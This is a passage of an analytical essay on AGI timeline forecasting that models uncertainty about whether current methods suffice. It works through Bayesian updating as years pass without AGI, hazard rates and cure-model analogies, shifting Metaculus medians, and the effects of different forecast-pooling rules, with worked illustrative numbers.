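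If the quartiles of 2039 and 2065 describe a typical panelist, they also understate how far apart the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all of the panel's questions, disagreement between experts and individual experts' uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. If the same split held here and the spreads were roughly bell-shaped, the middle half of the panel's combined distribution would cover about 37 years instead of 26.

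The remaining 20% also includes outcomes other than no AGI by 2100, because the question was whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. A system might reach the standard without convincing them, or match every professional but cost ten times as much. Questions about what panelists will say have caused confusion before. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers describe an error, since corrected, in how the institute presented one.

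Since a 2022 tournament, opinion among superforecasters seems to have changed more about when AGI will come than about whether it will. That year, the institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The 2026 superforecasters' medians imply roughly 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The chance of arrival after 2100 or never fell only from about 25% to 20%, so most of the probability gained before mid-century came from the decades between 2050 and 2100. The comparison is loose because the people and the questions changed between the surveys.

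Recent results give reasons to distrust the panel's dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that benchmark performance had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it by more than AI experts had. Panelists could move their 2050 date a decade earlier without changing their 80% figure, because faster progress on coding tests is weak evidence about whether a war or a missing idea will stop AGI for good.

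## How years without arrival, and new evidence, change the weight

Suppose a forecaster starts in January 2027 with the running example's curves and q at 40%. She gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If nobody has built it by January 2037, she should be less confident that current methods are enough, because if they were, AGI would probably have arrived by then.

### Updating on no arrival

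In her forecast, current methods suffice in 600 of 1,000 possible futures, and AGI arrives within ten years in 482 of those, which leaves 118. The other 400 need a new paradigm, and AGI arrives within ten years in only 14 of them, which leaves 386. By January 2037 AGI has not arrived, so she knows that her future is among the remaining 504. Of these, 386 need a new paradigm, so her q is now 386/504, or 77%.

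Written as a formula, the weight after t years without AGI is

q_t = q × [1 − F_N(t)] / {(1 − q) × [1 − F_S(t)] + q × [1 − F_N(t)]}

This is Bayes' rule, the same formula that gave the insight branch's share of the post-2100 mass, with the present date in place of 2100.

To find her new median, she discards the probability on dates that have passed and finds the date that splits the rest in half. The figures are illustrative.

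| Years without AGI | Updated q | Median date | Remaining wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2037 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 52% | 2043 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 77% | 2062 | 25.3 |
| 15 | 91% | 2074 | 32.8 |
| 20 | 96% | 2083 | 36.3 |
| 30 | 99% | 2098 | 41.3 |

After ten years without AGI, her median has moved from 10 years after the start to 35 years after it. If AGI hasn't arrived after 84 years, she has no median, because by then she thinks it more likely than not that AGI will never come.

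As years pass without AGI, her median date moves later at a rate of f(t)/(2 × f(m)) years per year, where f is the density of her original forecast, t is the present and m is the current median. It moves quickly when her original forecast gave a high probability to the present year and a low probability to the years around the current median. In January 2034, seven years into the forecast, the median is moving later by about four years per year.

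With the fast-insight curve, ten years without AGI still raise q from 40% to 66%, but the remaining wait lengthens only from 7.2 to 7.9 years.

A small initial q can also grow large, rising from 5% to 20% after ten years without AGI and to 66% after twenty. But a q of exactly zero stays at zero, so a forecaster who starts there can only conclude that current methods are taking longer than she expected. After five years without AGI she expects to wait another 3.1 years, and after ten years another 3.0. She could keep forecasting AGI in about three years for a long time without breaking any rule of probability, because her mistake would be starting with a q of zero.

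### How a receding date can be coherent

The forecaster with q at 40% could have published the whole table in January 2027, because each row shows what she already believed would follow from that many years without AGI. Her date keeps moving later, which can look like an excuse, but she is applying the beliefs she started with. If she reached 2037 without AGI and kept q at 40% with the same two curves, her forecast would be incoherent.

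FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) states a common objection to predictable changes of mind, that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to tell which direction they will update. Strictly, the rule is that the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their current probability. In 2027 the forecaster sees about a 50% chance that ten years will pass without AGI, in which case her q will be 77%. Otherwise AGI will have arrived, and from its early date alone she will infer only a 3% chance that it took a new paradigm. The weighted average of 77% and 3% is 40%, which is her q in 2027.

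The direction of the change can be very predictable. She is more than 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive in the first year and that her q will therefore end the year slightly higher. Her expected q still stays the same, because q would fall a lot in the unlikely case that AGI did arrive.

The same averaging limits how often a probability can grow. *Predictable updating about AI risk* states the rule that nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their own probability later doubling. In the running example, q doubles to 80% if AGI hasn't arrived by late 2037, which the forecaster gives a 48% chance. Someone who says that q is 40% now but will probably be above 80% in a few years has broken the rule and should raise q today.

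### The same effect in hazard rates

The hazard rate, the chance of arrival in the next short interval given none so far, equals the density divided by the probability that AGI hasn't arrived. For the two-branch forecast this gives

h(t) = (1 − q_t) × h_S(t) + q_t × h_N(t)

where h_S and h_N are the hazard rates of the two branches. The combined hazard is their average, but the weights are the updated ones, so each year without AGI shifts weight towards the slower branch.

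In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan showed that a mixture of groups with constant hazards has a falling hazard. Suppose that AGI has a constant hazard of 12% a year in one branch and 1% in the other, and the branches start with equal weights. The combined hazard starts at 6.5% and falls to 3.7% after ten years without AGI and 1.4% after thirty, although the hazard within each branch stays the same. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, attributes this fall, which can look like a paradox, to the low-hazard group's growing share of the surviving population.

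The effect can even outweigh rising hazards. Between years 5 and 9 of the running example, with q starting at 40%, the sufficiency branch's hazard rises from 20.5% to 23.6% a year and the insight branch's from 0.3% to 0.9%. The combined hazard falls from 10.0% to 7.2%, because q has gone from 52% to 72%. Its slope is

h′(t) = (1 − q_t) × h_S′(t) + q_t × h_N′(t) − q_t × (1 − q_t) × [h_S(t) − h_N(t)]²

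The first two terms are the average slope within the branches. The last term is the effect of the changing weights, which is largest when the forecaster is unsure which branch she is in and the branches' hazards are far apart. In year 7, the average slope adds 0.3 percentage points a year and the changing weights subtract 1.2.

In the first five years, though, the combined hazard rises from almost nothing to 10% a year, while the chance that current methods suffice falls from 60% to 48%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) discuss this pattern in ordinary searches in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. Suppose a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. If the first seven are empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to one in three, but the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to one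 in three, because only one drawer is left. Likewise, as years pass without arrival, a forecaster can raise the probability of arrival next year while lowering the probability of arrival this century.

### What medical statistics can and can't estimate

Doctors meet a similar problem when a treatment cures some patients and only delays a relapse in others. Boag (1949) estimated the proportion of cancer patients whom treatment had cured, and Berkson and Gage (1952) developed the mixture form that statisticians still use. Farewell (1982) let the chance of belonging to the cured group depend on each patient's characteristics. In these mixture cure models, the proportion of patients who haven't relapsed by time t is

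S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t)

where c is the cured fraction and S_u is the survival curve of the uncured. Treating relapse as the arrival of AGI gives the insight branch of the running example, with c at 15%.

Estimating c requires long follow-up. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state that follow-up must extend beyond the time by which every uncured patient would have relapsed. If it stops sooner, a patient still well at the end may be cured or may relapse later, and the data can't show which. Statisticians often judge by eye whether follow-up was sufficient, looking for a long flat stretch at the end of the survival curve. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that this can lead them to overestimate the cured fraction.

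The errors can matter in practice. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe an analysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later follow-up. The early estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in unpredictable directions.

The same thing happens with AGI forecasts. Here is the running example's insight branch beside an invented alternative. The alternative gives a 50% chance of no arrival and spreads the other 50% over a lognormal distribution with a median of 27 years and a log standard deviation of 0.675.

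| Years from January 2027 | Arrival curve with 15% never | Arrival curve with 50% never |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 28.1% |
| 73 | 65.8% | 46.5% |

The curves stay within 0.3 points of each other for the first twenty years. Even someone who could watch thousands of worlds until 2047 would struggle to tell whether 15% or 50% of them would never produce AGI.

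Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe a numerical check on follow-up, which divides the share of uncured patients who haven't relapsed by the share of all patients who haven't. The result should be below 5%. In the running example, the insight branch's result is 66% at January 2100, and the branch would need about 276 years of follow-up, until 2303, to pass. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) deals with the related problem of how much follow-up a study needs.

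Some methods estimate the cured fraction from shorter follow-up. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) adds a correction for the bias that insufficient follow-up causes. But these methods start from a record of relapses, and AGI has no equivalent record because it is a single case that hasn't happened yet.

This makes the record so far nearly useless for estimating q directly. The probability of seeing no AGI by now is (1 − q) × (1 − F_S) + q × (1 − F_N). As long as the insight branch is the slower one, this probability rises linearly with q, so the value of q that best fits the record is always 100%, as it would have been in 1960. A sensible estimate depends on a starting weight and two branch curves, which have to come from somewhere other than the record of arrivals.

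### Evidence from what AI can do

Forecasters can also learn from evidence other than the passing of years without arrival. If an observation is more likely in one branch than in the other, the forecaster multiplies her odds on that branch by the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability in that branch divided by its probability in the other. A larger ratio means stronger evidence.

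Suppose a forecaster with q at 50% is about to learn whether a new model can solve a kind of problem that earlier ones couldn't. She gives success a probability of two-thirds if current methods suffice and one-third if they don't. Either result would then be two-to-one evidence, so success would lower her q to 33% and failure would raise it to 67%. In the running example, her median would move from 14 years to about 9 after a success, or to about 26 after a failure.

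Good and bad news each move her q by 17 points, but bad news moves her median more than twice as far, because her probability is more spread out after the original median than before it. Her original forecast puts about 12 percentage points of probability in the five years before that median and another 12 in the twelve years after it.

Before the test, she considers the two results equally likely. Her expected q afterwards is 50%, the same as now, but the average of her two possible medians is 17.5 years, later than her current median of 14. So she can coherently expect her median to move later on average. FutureSearch's rule applies to probabilities, and people who follow only a published median can easily misapply it.

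Years without AGI also have a likelihood ratio, (1 − F_N)/(1 − F_S). In the running example it is only 1.03 after two years, 1.6 after five and 4.9 after ten. A single test result with a likelihood ratio of two therefore shifts the odds about as much as six years without AGI. Over the next few years, forecasters will probably learn more about q from what AI systems can do than from AGI's absence.

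The ratio is hard to estimate. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Daniel Kokotajlo listed observations that would change his forecast. AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to an earlier arrival, and growth of twofold or less to a later one. Revenue is reasonable evidence about dates but weaker evidence about q, because AI could earn a lot of money while still lacking something that AGI needs. Another item on his list, how much AI systems improve with more time on a task compared with people, bears more directly on q. If AI systems stopped improving after a few hours on tasks where people keep making progress for months, that would be hard to explain without a missing ability.

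Several results are also weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. Three independent benchmark results, each twice as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't, would lower q from 50% to 11%. If one change in training produced all three, the forecaster may have learned little more than from the first, which on its own lowers q to 33%.

Good news can also change the branch curves, and a confident short forecast loses credibility faster when its date passes. Suppose rapid progress persuades a forecaster to shorten the sufficiency branch's median from six years to four. Ten years without AGI would then favor the insight branch by 15 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, raising a q of 40% to 91%.

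### A real series of receding dates

Metaculus has published a running forecast since January 2020, when a user called Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its standard is far below doing nearly all human cognitive work. The original version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for one system that can do four things:

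- pass a Turing test of the type that would win a Loebner silver prize, by holding a conversation like a person's
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten past exams in its training data
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

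According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the Metaculus median for human-like AI once reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. January 2026 has now passed. Saved copies of the Metaculus site show more recent medians, though their dates may be slightly off.

| Copy | Median for weakly general AI | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
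| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 |
| Metaculus, 20 October 2025 | May 2027 | 19 |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 |

The median forecast moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, less than the passage of time without arrival should have moved it alone. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If we draw straight lines between these points and discard everything before late July 2026, the new median is around mid-2029, more than two years later than the original. So either other evidence moved the median earlier, or many forecasters didn't adjust for the time that had passed.

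Weakly general AI may already have arrived. Under the original rules, the question resolves to the day developers first publicly described a system that later qualifies, so a forecaster who thinks an existing system will qualify may choose a past date. In the October 2026 copy, the 25th percentile is 23 September 2026, a month before the copy, so about a quarter of the probability is on dates already past. Some of that may reflect this belief, and some may come from old forecasts that nobody has revised.

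Other changes could also have moved the median. New forecasters join, others leave, and people reconsider what the four tests require. In October 2025 the median jumped five months in ten days, far more than ten days of waiting could explain. Forecasters can also change their models without learning anything new about AI. When AI Futures Project compared its old and new models, the date for a superhuman coder had moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before AI reached that level. The project attributed only 0.6 years to slower-than-expected growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

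Metaculus's companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), gives another reason not to treat the delay as evidence that q has risen. It sets a higher standard, so doubts about current methods should delay its median at least as much. But between the copies of 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026, its median moved four months earlier, from June to February 2033, while the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later. Doubts about the four tests would explain that difference better than doubts about the paradigm.

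## What different pooling rules do to disagreement about the weight

The Metaculus medians combine many people's forecasts, and different rules for combining the same forecasts can give medians that are years apart. Suppose two forecasters accept both curves of the running example and disagree only about q. An optimist about current methods puts q at 20% and has a median of 7.2 years, while a sceptic puts it at 80% and has a median of 35.6. Two common pooling rules give them a joint median of 14 years, and a third gives 21.4. All these figures are illustrative.

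### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The *linear pool* averages the forecasters' probabilities at each date. The optimist gives AGI a 64.9% chance of arriving by January 2037 and the sceptic gives it 18.9%, so their linear pool is 41.9%. A single forecaster with q at 50% has the same figure, and a line of algebra explains why. If the two weights are q₁ and q₂, the pool is

½[(1 − q₁)F_S + q₁F_N] + ½[(1 − q₂)F_S + q₂F_N] = (1 − q̄)F_S + q̄F_N

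where q̄ is the average of q₁ and q₂. The linear pool therefore matches a forecaster with the average q at every date, and its median is 14 years. The same is true of larger groups, with a weighted average of q if some members count for more than others.

*Quantile averaging* averages the forecasters' dates at each percentile, so the joint median is the average of 7.2 and 35.6, or 21.4 years. Anyone who averages two published medians is using this rule. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the two methods vertical and horizontal averaging, after the direction of averaging on a graph of arrival curves.

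No single value of q produces the quantile-averaged forecast from the two branch curves. Matching its 10th percentile of 4.4 years requires a q of 67%, matching its median requires 60%, and matching its 75th percentile of 47 years requires 49%.

### Averaging odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The *geometric mean of odds* for two forecasters is the square root of the product of their odds, calculated at each date. With n forecasters, it is the nth root. For January 2037 the optimist's odds are 1.85 and the sceptic's are 0.233, so the geometric mean is 0.656, which is a probability of 39.6%.

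With two equally weighted forecasters, this rule always has the same median as the linear pool. If their probabilities at some date are F₁ and F₂, the pooled odds are even when

F₁ × F₂ = (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂)

The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − F₁ − F₂ + F₁F₂, so the condition reduces to F₁ + F₂ = 1. That is also when the average of the two probabilities is one half.

The rules differ at other dates. If a is the average of the two probabilities and d is half their difference, the square of the geometric mean of the odds is (a² − d²)/[(1 − a)² − d²]. After the median, a is larger than 1 − a, so subtracting d² removes a bigger share of the denominator than of the numerator. This makes the geometric mean higher than the linear pool's odds, a/(1 − a). Before the median, it is lower. The geometric mean of odds therefore gives less probability than the linear pool to both very early and very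 late arrival.

| | Optimist | Sceptic | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (years) | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 25th percentile (years) | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Median (years) | 7.2 | 35.6 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| 75th percentile (years) | 13.8 | 80 | 48 | 47 | 40 |
| 90th percentile (years) | 48 | none | 140 | none | 107 |
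| Post-2100 mass | 6.8% | 27.4% | 17.1% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds have the same median when there are two forecasters, but their medians can differ when there are more. If three forecasters give AGI a 90%, 40% and 15% chance of arriving by some date, the linear pool is 48.3% and the geometric mean of odds is 50.5%, so only the geometric mean of odds has reached its median by then.

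### What each rule does to the chance of no arrival

The optimist gives a 3% chance that AGI never arrives, and the sceptic gives 12%. Their linear pool gives 7.5%, because it averages the probabilities of "never" just as it does those for any date.

Quantile averaging gives a 12% chance of no arrival. The sceptic has no date for any percentile above the 88th, which amounts to an infinite wait. Averaging that with the optimist's date still gives an infinite wait, so the pooled curve also levels off at 88%. In general, the pooled chance of no arrival equals the highest chance any panelist gives it. If one panelist in a hundred gave no arrival 60% and the other 99 gave it zero, quantile averaging would leave the panel without a median, while the linear pool would put the chance of no arrival at 0.6%.

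Averaging only the available dates doesn't help, because a higher percentile can then get an earlier date. The pair's 87th percentile is 131 years, but their 90th would be 48 years, since only the optimist has a date there.

The geometric mean of odds gives about a 6% chance of no arrival. The odds of no arrival are 0.031 for the optimist and 0.136 for the sceptic, and the square root of their product is 0.065. If any member puts the chance of no arrival at zero and nobody puts it at 100%, the product is zero, and so is the group's chance.

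A group can also pool its forecasts by taking the median. Taylor and Meng prove that for an odd number of forecasters, taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each percentile. With an even number, the two curves can differ. For the optimist and the sceptic, taking the median probability is the same as the linear pool, and taking the median date is the same as quantile averaging.

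| Pooling rule | Group's never-arrives mass | Members at 3% and 12% | Members at 0%, 3% and 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | the mean | 7.5% | 5% |
| Quantile averaging | the largest value | 12% | 12% |
| Geometric mean of odds | zero if any member gives zero | 6.1% | 0% |
| Median forecaster | the median | 7.5% or 12% | 3% |

When everyone shares the same branches, the median forecaster is the person with the median q. Using the median keeps one extreme answer from skewing the group's forecast, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If three members have a q of 10%, 20% and 90%, their pooled post-2100 mass is 6.8%, compared with 13.7% under the linear pool.

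A very small probability can affect the geometric mean of odds almost as much as a zero. A forecaster with q at zero gives about a 1 in 60,000 chance that AGI will not arrive by 2100, a figure that comes entirely from the median and spread of her sufficiency curve. The sceptic gives 27%. The geometric mean of their odds yields a post-2100 mass of about 0.24%, while the linear pool yields 13.7%. Her figure has this much influence on the geometric mean even though she may have chosen the median and spread to fit the next twenty years and never thought about 2100.

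### When forecasters also disagree about the branches

Real forecasters rarely share the same F_N, and the linear pool handles this in a way that is easy to miss. Each person contributes q times their own insight-branch curve, so the insight curve of the group is

(q₁ × F_N₁ + q₂ × F_N₂) / (q₁ + q₂)

In the insight branch, the sceptic's curve counts four times as much as the optimist's because he gives that branch four times as much probability. The ratio is reversed in the sufficiency branch, where each person's curve is weighted in proportion to 1 − q.

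Someone might instead average the two values of q, average the two insight curves equally, and rebuild the forecast from those averages, which gives a different answer. In the next table, one of the pair uses the running example's slow insight curve and the other uses the fast-insight variant.

| | Arrival by January 2037 | Post-2100 mass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, sceptic has the fast curve | 58.0% | 8.0% |
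| Linear pool, sceptic has the slow curve | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| Averaging q and the curves separately | 52.0% | 11.4% |

The separate method can't distinguish the first two rows because it doesn't account for who holds which curve. A sceptic with the fast curve thinks that AGI needs a discovery and that it will come soon, and the linear pool keeps those two beliefs together.

There is still a case for separate averaging. If the group learned that AGI needed a new paradigm, the linear pool would give more weight to the sceptic's search time than the optimist's, because he had considered that outcome more likely. This follows Bayes' rule for competing models. But someone can be right about the limits of language models and know little about how long discoveries take. A group that thinks so could ask historians of science for F_N and AI researchers for q. This would deliberately combine different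 people's knowledge, but both sets of experts would need to use the same definition of a new paradigm.

### The case for averaging dates

The main defence of quantile averaging is the 2013 paper *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, by Lichtendahl and colleagues. They prove that averaging quantiles gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), but always with a lower variance. They also tested both rules on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better, both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

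Disagreement among the members makes the variance of a linear pool larger than that of a quantile average. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear pool's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. One example combines two bell-curve predictions of the number of cases in an outbreak, with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. The quantile average is one bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 12.7.

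Averaging dates can therefore completely hide a two-branch disagreement. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that quantile averages of normal curves always have one peak, while linear pools may have several. The guarantee that both methods give the same mean also does not help in the running example, where the mean is infinite for any q above zero.

Results in other fields are mixed. According to Taylor and Meng, averaging probabilities was more accurate than averaging quantities in some studies of electricity prices and less accurate in another. The two rules did about equally well at forecasting wave heights. Several studies of probability distributions from human experts in many fields found that averaging probabilities was noticeably better, because averaging dates or quantities produced ranges that were too narrow. Those studies are the closest match to AGI forecasting,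 where the inputs are also expert judgements. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line between the vertical and the horizontal, with the angle set by past results, which don't exist for AGI.

### The case against the linear pool

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any linear pool, or weighted average, of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and less sharp than it should be. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events she calls 70% likely happen.

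The average of two calibrated forecasts can be too cautious. For example, one forecaster always gives 50% to an event that happens half the time, while another has inside information and always gives either zero or 100%, correctly. Both are calibrated. Their average is always 25% or 75%, but the event happens every time the average is 75%, because half the weight goes to the forecaster who has no inside information.

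Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average with a curve fitted to past outcomes, which isn't possible for a single event that hasn't happened yet. It also isn't clear that AGI forecasters are calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) finds that the ordinary linear pool can be useful when experts are overconfident, because its extra width makes up for their overly narrow ranges. A forecaster who extends a trend without accounting for q is overconfident in this way.

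Averaging also can't combine separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people both start with q at 50%, and independent evidence moves one to 20% and the other to 40%. Someone with all the evidence would multiply their odds, 0.25 × 0.67, to get odds of 0.17, or a probability of 14%, which is lower than either estimate. The linear pool gives 30% and the geometric mean of odds gives 29%. But most AI forecasters read the same papers and benchmark results, so multiplying their odds would count that evidence twice.

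### The case for averaging odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds say that the linear pool wastes information. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with one in a trillion. If the second forecaster has good reasons for such a low figure, the pooled probability should reflect the difference. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the related logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence, since evidence is additive in log odds.

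Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the group pools first or updates first, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. After ten years without AGI, Bayes' rule raises the optimist's q to 55% and the sceptic's to 95%, for an average of 75%. But someone who started from their pooled q of 50% would now be at 83%. The geometric mean of the optimist's and sceptic's updated odds also gives 83%, because ten years without AGI multiply everyone's odds by 4.9.

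Critics reply that the linear pool gives the same answer if the group also updates its trust in its members. The sceptic had given an 81% chance to ten years without AGI and the optimist 35%, so the sceptic should now have about 70% of the weight. With those weights, the linear pool also gives 83%. These critics argue that keeping the weights equal after one member has predicted better ignores evidence.

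The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a more basic objection. Three experts are considering three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry each outcome should get a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. One reader suggested rescaling the results to total 100%. The reply was that the chance of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

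The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which one expert puts sun, cloud and rain at 60%, 36% and 4%, and another puts them at 75%, 5% and 20%. The pooled forecast is 75%, 15% and 10%. Pooling the optimist's and the sceptic's whole timelines this way, with each year as an outcome and "never" as one more, gives a never-arrives probability of about 7% and a post-2100 probability of about 16%, both close to the linear pool's figures. The tail in the earlier table is therefore thin mostly because the odds of arrival were pooled separately at each date.

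Pooling date by date can also give the years in between a higher probability than either forecaster does. The optimist gives a 16.6% chance of arrival between January 2037 and January 2047, and the sceptic gives 13.8%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds at each date gives a 39.6% chance of arrival by the first and 59.4% by the second, which leaves 19.8% for the decade between. The updating argument also fails here, because the order of pooling and updating changes the result. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2037, pooling the pair's updated odds gives a 30% chance of arrival in the next ten years, while updating their old pooled curve gives 33%.

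The best evidence for averaging odds is its record on single yes-or-no questions. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* point out that averaging odds has consistently beaten averaging probabilities on Metaculus. One of them also simulated a group of calibrated experts who all watched the same stream of evidence but stopped at different, unknown times. The experts with more extreme probabilities had usually watched for longer, so a rule that gave extreme answers more influence did better. Something similar could be true of q if the most confident forecasters follow AI research most closely, but they might equally be the most stubborn.

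In another comment, nine people out of ten correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and one says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1%, which would make every ticket well worth buying. A reply gives the opposite case, in which nine people guess that they have almost no chance of catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. Both examples have the same numbers, so no pooling rule can be right in both.

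The choice of pooling rule hardly matters when a group's members mostly agree. Samotsvety's eight forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2100 at between 67% and 93%, and their pooled estimate was 81% under one rule and 82% under the other.

### Which rule suits a hidden yes-or-no fact

When there are no past results to test the rules on, Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing one that fits the reason forecasters disagree. The linear pool treats forecasts as alternative possible futures and keeps the differences between them. Quantile averaging treats each forecast as a noisy estimate of the same distribution, so high and low estimates cancel out.

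Current methods either suffice for AGI or they don't, so a compromise between the two answers can't be right. Suppose one forecaster is certain that current methods will produce AGI in 5 to 15 years, and another is certain that it needs a discovery and will take 30 to 50. Each considers every date in their range equally likely. Quantile averaging gives a range of 17.5 to 32.5 years and puts 83% of the resulting probability between years 15 and 30, when both forecasters are sure that AGI won't arrive. The linear pool gives those years no probability. The geometric mean of the odds that AGI has arrived by a given date is undefined throughout those years, because the first forecaster's odds are infinite and the second's are zero.

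CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, makes the same slip. It recommends combining forecasts with mixture models, which are linear pools. In its example, one method gives 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs, another gives 1.5 to 2, and the combined model "might predict 2-3 years". A mixture of those two ranges would put no probability between 2 and 3 years.

Averaging probabilities is therefore the right way to combine the branches. Advocates of averaging odds agree. One of them recommends it when models rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and gives the example of forecasting transformative AI first by assuming transformer-like methods and then by assuming emulated minds.

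The optimist and the sceptic each give some probability to both possible answers. Once they agree on a q, the law of total probability determines the rest of the curve, but they could reach that q by averaging their probabilities or by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If their values are 20% and 80%, both methods give 50%. If they are 5% and 50%, averaging probabilities gives 27.5%, which puts the post-2100 mass at 9.4%, and averaging odds gives 19%, which puts it at 6.4%. The higher figure makes sense if one forecaster is probably right and nobody can tell which, and the lower one if the forecaster at 5% probably has evidence the other lacks.

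Quantile averaging may still be useful inside a branch. Suppose two forecasters extend the same trend but measure it slightly differently, so their F_S medians are 5 and 7 years, with the same log standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging their dates gives a lognormal curve with a median of 6 years and the same log standard deviation, which is reasonable if the difference is measurement error. A group could therefore average dates within the sufficiency branch and probabilities between the branches. It would have to ask every member for q and both curves, because many combinations of the three can give the same overall median.

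## How published surveys, platforms and reviews have handled the question

Forecasters are rarely asked for q itself. The best-known aggregates combine people's estimates of when AI will arrive, or of the chance that it arrives by a given date. Doubts about current methods can affect such a forecast only through later dates or lower probabilities, and some common ways of processing the answers remove part of that effect. Most of the examples come from 2022 and 2023, so their dates are no longer current, but the same problems would affect any forecast combined in the same way.

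### Leaving out people who have no date

In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety forecast when an AI would pass a hard version of the Turing test. In this version, the judges try to unmask the AI, and its human rival has better general knowledge than 95% of people and can consult experts. The average date by which the forecasters gave an AI a 90% chance of passing was 2164.

Only six people contributed to that average. Their dates were 2075, 2088, 2120, 2200, 2250 and 2250, which average 2163.8. The other two had no date for 90% because they put the chance that AGI ever arrives at between 80% and 90%. Samotsvety entered them as "N/A" and left them out.

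The two forecasters without a 90% date had the earliest medians in the group, 2034 and 2035. The published median of 2041 is an average over all eight forecasters, while the 2164 in the same row of the summary covers only the six with a 90% date. The medians of those six average 2044.

Both cited catastrophe rather than a missing idea, but the same calculation would also drop a forecaster who thought researchers might never find the insight they needed.

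Averaging probabilities would have kept all eight forecasters. If the two who were left out level off at 85%, the group average reaches 90% when the other six average about 92%, probably around 2200, and it can never exceed about 96%. Samotsvety did average probabilities for fixed dates, so its 81% for 2100 includes everyone.

### What a fitted curve adds and removes

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 40 for one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the resulting curves.

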